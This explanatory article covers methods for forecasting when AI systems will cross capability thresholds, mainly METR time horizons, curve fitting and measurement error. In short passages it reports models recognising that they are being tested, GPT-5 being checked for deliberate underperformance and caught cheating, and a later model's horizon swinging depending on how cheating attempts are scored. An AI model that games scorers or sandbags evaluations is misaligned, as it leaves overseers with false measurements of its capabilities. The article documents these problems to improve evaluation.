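# Forecasting when AI systems will reach capability thresholds when release and testing hide part of what they can do

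## What a threshold forecast is made of

A threshold forecast estimates when an AI system will first reach a stated level of ability. The forecaster fits a curve to a record of past systems' capabilities, then extends it to find the date when it reaches that level. These dates matter to people who have to prepare. Many developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of their day, have committed to matching their safeguards to measured capabilities, and governments that write contingency plans need some idea of how long they have.

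A threshold forecast has five parts. The capability threshold is the level of ability the forecaster is watching for, and the forecast predicts when a system will first reach it. The measure expresses ability as a number. The past observations are earlier systems' results on that measure, each with its date. The curve runs through those observations and extends into the future. The resolution rule defines what counts as crossing the threshold, so that people who see the same test result years later can agree on whether the forecast came true.

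The wording of the threshold alone can move the answer by decades. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median answer put even odds on machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047. For the full automation of labour, the median answer in the same survey was 2116. (Language models drafted most of that review, which the think tank RAND published, and the researchers checked and revised it.)

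### Time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Most of the numbers in recent forecasts come from two measures. The first is a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes to do the task. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

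In December 2025, METR put the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. This means the model should finish about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person nearly five hours. At 80% success, the horizon fell to 27 minutes. The hours refer to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the model runs, and a five-hour horizon does not mean that the model can replace a person for five hours of any job.

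A forecast also needs a rule for deciding when a model has crossed the threshold. In the same measurement, METR's upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to noise from limited test data. If the forecast had been about the first model with an eight-hour horizon, Opus 4.5 would have qualified by its upper limit but not by its central estimate. The rule therefore has to specify which estimate, set of tasks and tester to use. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus face this problem with every question, because they can only settle questions with concrete, verifiable criteria. Sarma and colleagues think these criteria tend to make the target narrower and easier than the broad idea behind it, which makes the platforms' dates earlier than those of expert surveys.

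The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), produced by the research organisation Epoch AI, statistically combines a model's results on many benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions or tasks) into a single score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and models the benchmark score as σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where σ is an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Fitting this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks let the researchers compare models that had never taken the same test. On the paper's scale, which the published index rescales, GPT-4 stands at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The researchers acknowledge that one number per model is a simplification. Claude models, for example, did better than their capability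 scores predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

### Why a straight line means constant doubling

Forecasters usually draw time horizons on a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios. The step from one minute to two is as tall as the step from one hour to two. Suppose the horizon starts at *H*₀ and doubles every *d* months. After *t* months it is

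*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*), or, taking logarithms to base 2, log₂ *H*(*t*) = log₂ *H*₀ + *t*/*d*.

The second form is the equation of a straight line with slope 1/*d*. The line rises one unit every *d* months, and each unit is one doubling, so *d* is the doubling time. With a doubling time of seven months, a one-hour horizon becomes two hours after seven months, four after fourteen and eight after twenty-one. A steeper line has a shorter doubling time, and if the line bends upwards, the doubling time is shrinking.

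Capability scores of the ECI type, by contrast, already behave like logarithms. Ho and colleagues found that the best score rose linearly, by about 0.55 of their units a year. They also found that the score tracks the logarithm of the time horizon fairly closely (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). By their conversion, a year's gain of 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by about 7.6, so the horizon doubles roughly every four months.

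Constant doubling in task length does not, however, establish steady growth in ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no measure of AI capability has units known to be equal in size, as degrees Celsius are for heat. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how hard tasks of different lengths are for AI. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. Lewis's objection does not undermine a forecast whose threshold is stated in hours, because that forecast depends on the trend continuing, not on its steps being equal. Fithian's result is more of a problem, because if some past doublings required little gain in ability, a line fitted through them may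 be too steep for the doublings still to come.

### From computing power to task length

People have long extrapolated exponential trends in computing. A New York Times column reprinted in The Indian Express cites the parallel of Moore's Law, Gordon Moore's observation that the density of components on a chip kept doubling, which held for more than 50 years. Early quantitative forecasts of AI likewise extrapolated an input, the computing power (or "compute") used to train a model. Amodei and Hernandez reported in 2018 that training compute had doubled about every 3.4 months since 2012. Two years later, Ajeya Cotra asked when affordable compute would match levels derived from estimates of the brain's computational capacity, and her median date for transformative AI was around 2050. Sarma and colleagues note that later analyses using the same kind of model with newer trend data give central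 dates around 2030. Such dates depend on a guess about how much compute a given ability requires, and no test of an existing system can check that guess directly.

Other researchers extrapolated benchmark scores, which at least measure what systems do. But models soon reach the top score on any one test, and early models all score zero on the hardest tests, so no single benchmark can track progress for long. The essay *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* argues that nobody can predict the benchmark scores of much later systems, because nobody has yet written benchmarks hard enough to challenge them.

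Kwa and colleagues got round this in March 2025 by using human working time as the common scale. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. Sixty-six are single steps that take 1 to 30 seconds, 97 take from a minute to around 30 hours, and seven are research engineering problems that take about eight hours each. A person needs three seconds to pick out the shell script from four file names, 56 minutes to infer the rules for converting data between two formats from examples and write a program that applies them, and eight hours to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics chips. Skilled people made more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours.

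The researchers then ran 13 models released between 2019 and 2025 on the same tasks, with automatic scoring. They estimated each model's horizon from how its success rate fell as tasks grew longer, and plotted the horizons against release dates. GPT-2, from February 2019, had a 50% horizon of about two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had one of around 50 minutes. That is a 1,500-fold increase, or about 10.6 doublings, in 72 months, a little under seven months per doubling. The fit through all the models also gave approximately seven months. "We definitely weren't expecting it to be such a clear trend," METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said in the New York Times column. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that varying the treatment of the human timings changed doubling times by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in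 those timings could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

Kwa and colleagues set the threshold for their headline forecast at one month of human work, or 167 hours, for two reasons. Richard Ngo has argued that an AI that outperformed most experts given a month would also surpass people at writing large applications or founding companies. A month is also roughly how long a new employee needs to start being useful, so a system with that horizon might pick up the background knowledge a job requires. Going from 50 minutes to 167 hours is an increase by a factor of 200, or 7.6 doublings. At seven months each, these take about 53 months, which leads from February 2025 to the summer of 2029. The researchers' central estimate is mid-2029, with a range of late 2028 to early 2031 in the paper's introduction and mid-2028 to mid-2030 in its discussion.

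Neither range covers whether the trend would change or whether results on these tasks carry over to real work, which the researchers regarded as most of their uncertainty. They also noted that using the faster 2024–2025 trend alone, which rested on only seven frontier models, could bring the date forward to early 2027.

### Masking and inflating factors

The observations in a threshold forecast are test results, which can be lower or higher than the ability being tested. A masking factor is anything that makes measured or public capability lower than what existing systems could do. For example, a student with bad eyesight who takes an exam without her glasses will score below what she knows. An inflating factor is anything that makes a measured score higher than the ability it is meant to show, such as seeing the exam questions the night before.

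Both have direct counterparts in AI. Some models can recognise that they are being tested and may change their behaviour, which can hide what they are able to do. Test questions that leak into a model's training data inflate its score. METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release raised both worries. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review the model's written reasoning. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and caught it cheating in many cases.

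Masking can also happen when the tests are sound. If a developer keeps its best model private, the public record includes only the second best. Forecasters would like to plot underlying capability, which is what the best existing system could do if tested as well as possible. The plotted points usually fall below that level, and if the gap grows or shrinks over the years, it changes the slope of the fitted line as well as its height.

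### Four dates

Withheld models and imperfect tests mean that "when AI can do X" may refer to any of four dates: when some system has the ability, when a test shows it, when the public can use it, and when people use it in ordinary work. Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish between a capability's existence, its deployment and its effect on society. They point out that a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

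A capability can exist well before the public has access to it. METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's internal research and published its findings in November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR described three unreleased models whose training had finished between July and October. Staff using the most capable internal model rated themselves around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. These ratings came from informal polls, which are poor evidence for the size of the gain, but they do show that staff were using the models before outsiders could try them.

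A model may be tested before release, as GPT-5 was, or months after, or no test may be able to measure the ability. Kwa and colleagues plotted each model at its release date, which they define as its first public announcement, so their mid-2029 forecast applies only to announced models. An unannounced system could pass the 167-hour threshold sooner.

Ordinary use can lag by much longer. Sarma and colleagues cite research on American factories, where productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after its first adoption, but they also note that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. METR's early evidence also pointed to a gap between capability and use. In the blog post accompanying *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR wrote that current systems could not reliably handle even remote executive assistance. In a randomised trial the same year, METR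 found that experienced developers took 19% longer with AI tools, but in early 2026 it estimated a speedup of about 20%.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents, working unaided, succeeded on 23% of internal research tasks that take humans two to four hours in March 2026 and 46% in October 2026. About ten months before that, Claude Opus 4.5 had completed about half of METR's test tasks that take humans nearly five hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* takes such gaps as proof that the time-horizon chart misleads people about what AI can do.

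Part of the gap comes from the kind of work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). An accurate chart of success on automatically scored tasks can still give the wrong date for a change in ordinary work. Naam also claims that ability in real work is growing more slowly than the chart implies. If he is right, adding a fixed delay to the test date would not correct the forecast. However, his comparison at 80% success covers one company from June to October, which is a short period for estimating a growth rate.

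## Turning a threshold into a measurable number

People usually describe a capability threshold in words, such as "an AI that can do a programmer's job". A forecaster has to turn that description into a level on a scale, and the choices they make in doing so, before fitting any curve, can move the forecast date by years.

### What different thresholds leave to judgement

A month-long time horizon is almost a measurable threshold, because Kwa and colleagues defined a month as 167 working hours. The forecaster still has to choose the success rate, the kind of work and the people whose completion times define task length. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (January 2026), METR points out that it set task lengths by timing skilled professionals. The best engineers at AI companies would have finished faster, so every task would have counted as shorter and every model's horizon would have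 been lower.

The kind of work matters far more. METR found that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for computer tasks that depend on vision were 40 to 100 times shorter. At seven months per doubling, a gap that size takes three to four years to close. Most projects that take a person months involve other people, while METR's tasks are self-contained. Because none of the tasks involve going back and forth with a human, METR says there is no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace an employee who gets ordinary feedback from a manager, or only one who works alone.

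The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, defines a threshold by the job an AI could do. Its "automated coder" could take over all the coding at a leading AI developer. No existing test measures this, so the group's forecasters have to guess what time horizon such a system would need. In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut his own requirement from three years to one, or from about 6,000 working hours to 2,000, without changing the definition of an automated coder. That removes 1.6 doublings from the path to the threshold, or eleven months if the time horizon doubles every seven months.

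The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, defines its Critical level for cybersecurity without a number. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. Someone has to decide how many systems count as "many", how well defended they must be and how often the model has to succeed. A forecaster can avoid these questions by predicting when OpenAI will declare that a model has reached the level. That prediction is easy to check, but the date depends on the company's caution as well as on the model. The alternative is to pick a proxy, such as a time horizon on hacking tasks, and argue that it corresponds to the definition.

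Some thresholds are rates of progress. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic's threshold is the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Checking this requires agreement on how to measure progress. People comparing forecasts can also have different thresholds in mind without noticing. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thezvi distinguishes an AI that can fully automate AI research and development from one that can do every digital task, giving dates for the first only alongside that definition.

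### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR first gives each task a length *t*, usually the geometric mean (the average on a logarithmic scale) of the times taken by people who completed it. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. METR estimates that using ordinary averages would raise the average task length by about 25%. Fithian reports that METR has no usable human timing for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, and relies on an expert's figure instead.

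Each model then attempts every task, typically eight times, and an automatic scorer marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to the results that gives the probability of success on a task of length *t*:

*p*(*t*) = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*)) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

Here σ is the S-shaped logistic function, and the logarithms are natural. METR estimates *h* and *β* for each model. When *t* equals *h*, *t*/*h* is 1 and the probability of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope *β* determines how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer.

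To find the horizon for any other success rate *p*, solve the same equation for *t*:

*t*ₚ = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*).

For 80% success, 1/*p* − 1 is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). The December 2025 figures for Claude Opus 4.5 are 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. The 50% horizon is 10.7 times the 80% horizon, which gives a *β* of about 0.58. With that slope, the curve predicts success on 96% of one-minute tasks, 71% of one-hour tasks and 33% of sixteen-hour tasks. Success falls slowly with task length, so a small error in the success rates can cause a large error in the horizon.

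METR chooses the *h* and *β* that make the observed results most likely. In symbols, it maximises

Σ *w* [*S* log *p* + (1 − *S*) log(1 − *p*)],

where the sum runs over all tasks, *S* is the share of attempts that passed and *p* is the curve's prediction for that task. The weight *w* stops groups of similar tasks from dominating the result. METR sorts its roughly 230 tasks into about 80 families and gives each task a weight of one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore has four times the weight of a single task, instead of sixteen times.

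The uncertainty interval comes from a bootstrap, which estimates how much a result would vary if the researchers had chosen other tasks. METR draws task families at random from the suite, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks. It fits the curve again to the resampled data and repeats the process many times. The interval is the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. For Claude Opus 4.5, it ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the January note's author wrote that he had no idea whether the "true" figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

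Drawing whole families matters because repeated attempts at one task add little information. Fithian found that 83% of the sets of attempts by one model on one task were all passes or all failures. If the attempts had been independent, with METR's fitted success rates, the figure would have been about 60%. A 50% horizon therefore suggests that the model nearly always solves some tasks of that length and nearly always fails others, rather than having an even chance at each.

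A forecaster might prefer a threshold at 80% or 99% success, since an employer would rarely accept work that fails half the time. But the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement, because it uses the same two fitted numbers as the 50% horizon. Better results on hard tasks can even lower it by making the fitted curve shallower. METR considers a 99% horizon impossible to estimate with the present task suite. An estimate would require about 300 highly varied tasks in every band of task length, with errors in well under 1% of the tasks themselves, because a few broken tasks could make even a perfect model appear to fall short of 99%.

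### How far the analysis can move the result

In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), METR examined how much its estimates would change under other reasonable modelling choices. It focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. The model's time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes was then the longest METR had measured.

The analysts had just corrected a mistake in their fitting procedure. Until 3 March, it had included a penalty on steep curves, a standard technique called regularization, which made every curve too shallow. This made the estimated 50% horizon too long for strong models, most of whose results lie above 50%, and too short for weak ones. The trend between them was therefore somewhat too steep. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

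The choice of curve also affects the measured horizon. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. Fitting those failures flattens the whole curve, which raises the 50% horizon. METR demonstrated this by counting all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as passes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. Alternative curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. When METR used part of the data to predict the rest, the most accurate alternative was a logistic curve with one slope shared by all models.

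Task lengths are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Many of the tasks with the longest recorded times are therefore probably shorter than recorded. Capping every task's length at eight hours reduced recent models' 50% horizons by 10 to 15%.

METR also tried SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"). The analysts added more noise to the task lengths, measured how much the horizon rose, and extended that relationship backwards to estimate the horizon without noise. For Opus 4.6, doubling the noise raised the horizon by a factor of about 1.57 on average, so they divided by 1.57 and got 7 hours 38 minutes. They stressed that this is uncertain, and for frontier models they could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

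About 15% of the tasks are public, so a model could have seen them in training. Leaving them out changed most models' 50% horizons by 5 to 10%, but cut Opus 4.6's by 40%. Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a set of five research engineering problems. Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at one of these problems, which Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is simply good at optimisation problems, and that a few tasks can greatly affect a model's measured horizon.

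The table shows how these choices change a single model's result. The values are METR's own, except the one for a shared slope, which is derived from METR's figures.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's estimate after the March correction | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passed | about 9 h |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Correction for noisy task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
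| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5 h 20 min |

A forecast about the first model to reach an eight-hour horizon would come true with this model under the first three rows of the table, but not under the last three. METR considers the choice of tasks, which often moves a horizon by a factor of two in either direction, a larger source of uncertainty than any of these decisions. The bootstrap interval already reflects that uncertainty. But the adjustments in the table all lower the horizon, so they are unlikely to cancel out. They also affect the newest models most. The noise correction made no substantial difference to 50% horizons before Opus 4.5, so applying it would lower the latest points and barely change the older ones.

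Other corrections have the opposite effect. METR ignores failed human attempts, although a failure after five hours is some evidence that the task takes longer than that. ErnestScribbler found that including them raised horizons by 28 to 47%. He could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger workers, which would make the recorded times for longer tasks too short and could also change the doubling time. METR's Tom Cunningham has raised a similar worry about acceleration in 2025, because the lengths of most of the longer tasks are only estimates.

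### When models reach the top of the suite

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, testers need tasks it fails as well as tasks it passes. The suite METR used until November 2026 has no task longer than 30 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the model's estimate was 12 hours, with an interval from about 5 hours to 66. David Rein of METR wrote on Twitter, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The interval comes from a bootstrap, and some of its random draws include few of the tasks the model failed, which leaves little data to bring the fitted curve down.

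A month-long threshold lies far above that ceiling. A model with the slope calculated above for Opus 4.5 would pass 60% of 30-hour tasks if its horizon were 60 hours (a week and a half of human work) and 73% if its horizon were 167 hours (a full month). If the suite contained ten 30-hour tasks, that difference would be about one task. The suite therefore cannot reliably show that a model has crossed the threshold, though it can show that the model is very capable.

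Cheating makes a model's time horizon harder to measure. A model cheats when it satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the task as intended, for instance by finding the expected answer instead of working it out. In METR's June 2026 results, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of 11.3 hours when attempts that involved cheating counted as failures, more than 270 hours when they counted as successes, and 71 hours under another scoring method. The lowest figure puts the model slightly behind Opus 4.6, while the highest puts it already past the 167-hour threshold, which the long-run trend in METR's January note reaches in 2030.

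Neither treatment is clearly right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure understates the model's ability if it could have done the task honestly, and counting it as a success overstates that ability if it could not. The highest figure is also nine times the length of the longest task in the suite, so it depends almost entirely on the shape of the curve. The three figures span more than four and a half doublings, so any forecast meant to be resolved using METR's measurements needs a rule on cheating written in advance.

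### Changing the test

Testers eventually have to replace a test suite that models have outgrown, and the new results may not be comparable with the old ones. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, replaced the original paper's test suite with a larger one and moved testing to different software. METR (2026) remeasured 14 of the 33 earlier models. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, some would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools, and some were too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. Most of the new estimates fell within the old intervals.

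The two suites can still give different trends, because the old intervals were wide enough to contain a set of small shifts in a consistent direction. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared the base-2 logarithms of the horizons for seven models that METR had measured on both suites. If the new suite had multiplied every horizon by the same factor, a line through the points would have had a slope of 1. Costa found a slope of 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. A gap of one doubling between two models on the old suite therefore became about 1.2 doublings on the new one, and a tenfold gap became roughly sixteenfold.

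If that slope applied to the whole trend, it would shorten a doubling time of seven months to 5.8 months without any change in the models. Forecasters who see faster progress after a change of suite need to rule this out first. But the evidence for the slope is weak. Dropping one model at a time moved it between 1.126 and 1.275, and Costa calculates that seven models would reliably reveal only a departure of about 25% from a slope of 1. Detecting a 10% departure would take about 31 models measured on both suites, if the results were equally noisy. He recommends deliberately choosing models that span the full range of past scores and come from different developers.

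Results can also depend on the scale the analyst uses for the scores. Costa made a similar comparison between MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, using six models. The slope was 0.976 when he converted the scores to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, and 1.984 when he took the logarithms of the scores.

Stating the threshold in training compute and converting it into a time horizon is unlikely to avoid these problems, because there is little data for the conversion. Costa collected public records on 62 AI systems up to August 2026 for his audit, and only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. All 35 systems with downloadable weights had compute estimates but no horizon, while 19 of the 27 closed systems had no compute estimate. The gaps are not random, because closed developers decide what to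 disclose. Of the 71 quantitative findings in his records, 52 came from METR's time-horizon programme, and these may share errors because they share tasks and methods.

On 20 November 2026, METR again changed how it measures AI capabilities. Kinniment and colleagues presented results for public models on abilities relevant to AI research and development, which their title describes as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure". They report an index called MCI alongside the time horizon, with appendices on how they estimated difficulty, checked the horizons and modelled the index. METR also added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models scored philosophical arguments, and according to Newsroom America they did worse than people.

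*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report from The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks on the new suite that take a person about a working week. If that week is a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, a 167-hour month is about two doublings away. Adding this result to the older trend raises the same problem as the January change, and a forecaster would need models measured on both suites to do it properly.

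A forecast that relies on METR's measurements may also resolve late. METR warns on its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page that, because its capacity is limited, it may measure a model some time after release or skip it. If METR skips the first model to cross a threshold, the forecast will resolve on a later one.

### Is each doubling an equal step?

METR's curve contains an assumption about difficulty. It treats every doubling of task length as the same increase in difficulty for AI, whether from 2 minutes to 4 or from 8 hours to 16. In an October 2026 reanalysis, Fithian dropped that assumption and let the data determine the relationship. In the simpler of his two models, the log-odds of success for AI system *j* are

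log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α*ⱼ − *β* *f*(log₂ *t*).

The number *α*ⱼ represents the system's ability. The function *f* converts human working time into difficulty and is the same for every system. Fithian modeled *f* as a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, and required only that difficulty never decrease as tasks get longer. His fuller model also estimates a separate difficulty for each task and allows for similarities between tasks in the same family.

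The fitted *f* is close to a straight line for most task lengths, but it is flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which is why the step from 3 minutes to 30 is so easy. To check that the extra flexibility was not just fitting noise, Fithian repeatedly left out a fifth of the task families and predicted the results on them. Both of his models scored better on average than a logistic curve with a shared slope on all twelve accuracy measures. Most of the gain came from GPT-4-era systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of these systems' new horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

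Doublings are therefore not equal steps in this suite, and the doublings from a few minutes to half an hour are weak evidence of how fast models can progress from hours to weeks.

METR's published chart may still be a good record of models' ability on these tasks, though a poorer record of task length. When Fithian rescaled the abilities *α*ⱼ and plotted them directly, they matched METR's published time horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), more closely than his own corrected horizons did. He explains that METR's straight-line fit uses each model's results on every task, and the flat stretch is only a small part of those. If the chart does record ability in this way, equal steps on it would mean roughly equal increases in the log-odds of success on a given task. This is a weaker claim than equal steps in ability in general, and Lewis's objection to treating any such score as a true scale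 of capability still applies.

The threshold for a month-long horizon is measured in hours, so a forecaster who extrapolates ability has to convert the result back into task length. This requires knowing how much difficulty rises between 30-hour and 167-hour tasks. Fithian's data stop at about 30 hours, and he sees no reason to assume that longer tasks will continue the straight line. If difficulty barely rises between a week and a month of work, a model that can do the week's work will soon be able to do the month's, but if it rises steeply, those two doublings of task length could take far longer than any two before them.

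## Fitting a trend and solving for the date

Once the threshold is a number, a forecaster who assumes constant doubling can find the date with one line of arithmetic. Setting the horizon in the earlier equation equal to the threshold and solving for time gives

date = start date + doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current horizon).

The logarithm counts the doublings still to come, and the formula multiplies them by the time each one takes.

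For example, METR's January 2026 table gives Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025, a time horizon of 320 minutes, compared with 289 minutes on METR's older suite. The threshold is again a month of work, 167 hours or 10,020 minutes. That is 31.3 times the starting horizon, or about five doublings (log₂ 31.3 = 4.97). From models released since 2023, METR estimated a doubling time of 130.8 days. The trend therefore reaches the threshold after 4.97 × 130.8 = 650 days, on 5 September 2027. METR's interval for the doubling time, 107 to 161 days, gives dates from 10 May 2027 to 2 February 2028.

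This exercise uses frozen data and is not a current forecast. METR has since lowered its recent horizon estimates by up to 20%, measured stronger models and replaced the test suite. The calculated date is also when a smooth trend line crosses 167 hours, but real models come out weeks or months apart, and some fall above the line and others below it.

### How errors carry over

If the threshold or the starting horizon is wrong by a factor of *k*, the number of doublings left changes by log₂ *k*, and the date moves by that many doubling times. A factor of two moves the date by one doubling time, here 130.8 days, however far away the threshold is. Lowering Opus 4.5's horizon by 20%, the largest reduction in METR's March correction, adds 0.32 doublings and delays the date by six weeks.

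An error in the doubling time is multiplied by the number of doublings left. METR's interval for the doubling time is 54 days wide, so the forecast date for a one-month horizon, five doublings away, has a range of almost nine months. The range is 15 months for a horizon of one working year (2,000 hours), which is 8.6 doublings away, and more than two years for a horizon of 125 working years, which is 15.5 doublings away.

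For a near threshold, the starting value can still be the larger source of error. METR's December interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, a spread of 3.5 doublings. Putting those two values into the formula gives dates from late December 2026 to late March 2028, a wider range than the one from uncertainty in the doubling time. A forecaster can reduce this error by starting from the value on the fitted line, which averages over many models, instead of the latest model's score.

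Errors in the forecast's starting point and in its slope are linked. If the newest model's measured horizon is too high, the forecast starts too high, and the fitted line is also too steep because that model pulls up its end. Both errors make the predicted date too early, so a forecaster who treats them as independent will make the range of dates too narrow.

### Doublings that speed up

Constant doubling is only one possible shape. Suppose the first doubling takes *d* days and each later one takes *r* times as long as the one before. Then *n* doublings take

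*d* × (1 − *r*ⁿ) / (1 − *r*) days.

When *r* is below 1, growth is faster than exponential, and the total time never exceeds *d*/(1 − *r*), however many doublings there are. With *r* = 0.9 and a first doubling that takes 130.8 days, the horizon becomes infinite after 1,308 days, in June 2029. The table applies the formula to the same starting point.

| Threshold | Each doubling takes 10% less time | Constant doubling time | Each doubling takes 10% more time |
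|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | May 2027 | September 2027 | January 2028 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | January 2028 | December 2028 | May 2030 |
| 125 years (250,000 hours) | October 2028 | June 2031 | January 2038 |

For the one-month threshold, the shape of the curve matters about as much as the uncertainty in the doubling time. For the 125-year threshold, the choice of shape moves the forecast date by more than nine years, and a 10% change in the doubling time with each doubling would be very hard to detect in past data covering five doublings.

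The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect growth in time horizons to speed up. An AI that outperformed people on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, because no task would be long enough to bring its success rate down to 50%. An exponential curve is finite on every date, so if such a system will ever exist, the horizon must at some point start growing faster than exponentially.

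The argument holds if people can do tasks of any length and an AI can eventually match them on all of these tasks. But it only establishes where the curve ends. Horizons could double at a constant rate for another ten years and then grow much faster, so the argument alone cannot justify putting *r* below 1 for the next five doublings. The group calls the matter confusing and says it depends on how one interprets very long horizons. Its model lets users choose an exponential curve or a slower one.

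That model starts from METR's trend and a guess at the horizon an automated coder would need. It converts the result into effective compute, meaning training compute adjusted for better algorithms, and then simulates how fast developers will accumulate it. The simulation allows for slower growth in chips, investment and energy, which would delay the date, and for AI taking over more of the research, which would bring it forward. The modellers run it many times with different values for the uncertain quantities, some estimated from data and others guessed.

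One of those quantities, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", plays a role similar to *r*. It sets how much harder or easier each doubling of the horizon is than the last. METR noted in January 2026 that changing this parameter alone could move the model's date for the first automated coder between 2028 and 2050, and that there was little data on its value. With everything else set to one modeller's own values, constant difficulty gave 2035. Values that make each doubling harder than the last can delay the date without limit.

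### Curves that level off

The opposite possibility is an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential at first, passes a bend and then flattens towards a ceiling. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted one to the horizons of the 15 models METR had classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (released 19 November 2025). The fit put the bend at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. Kwa and colleagues had earlier fitted the same kind of curve and found a bend far in the future.

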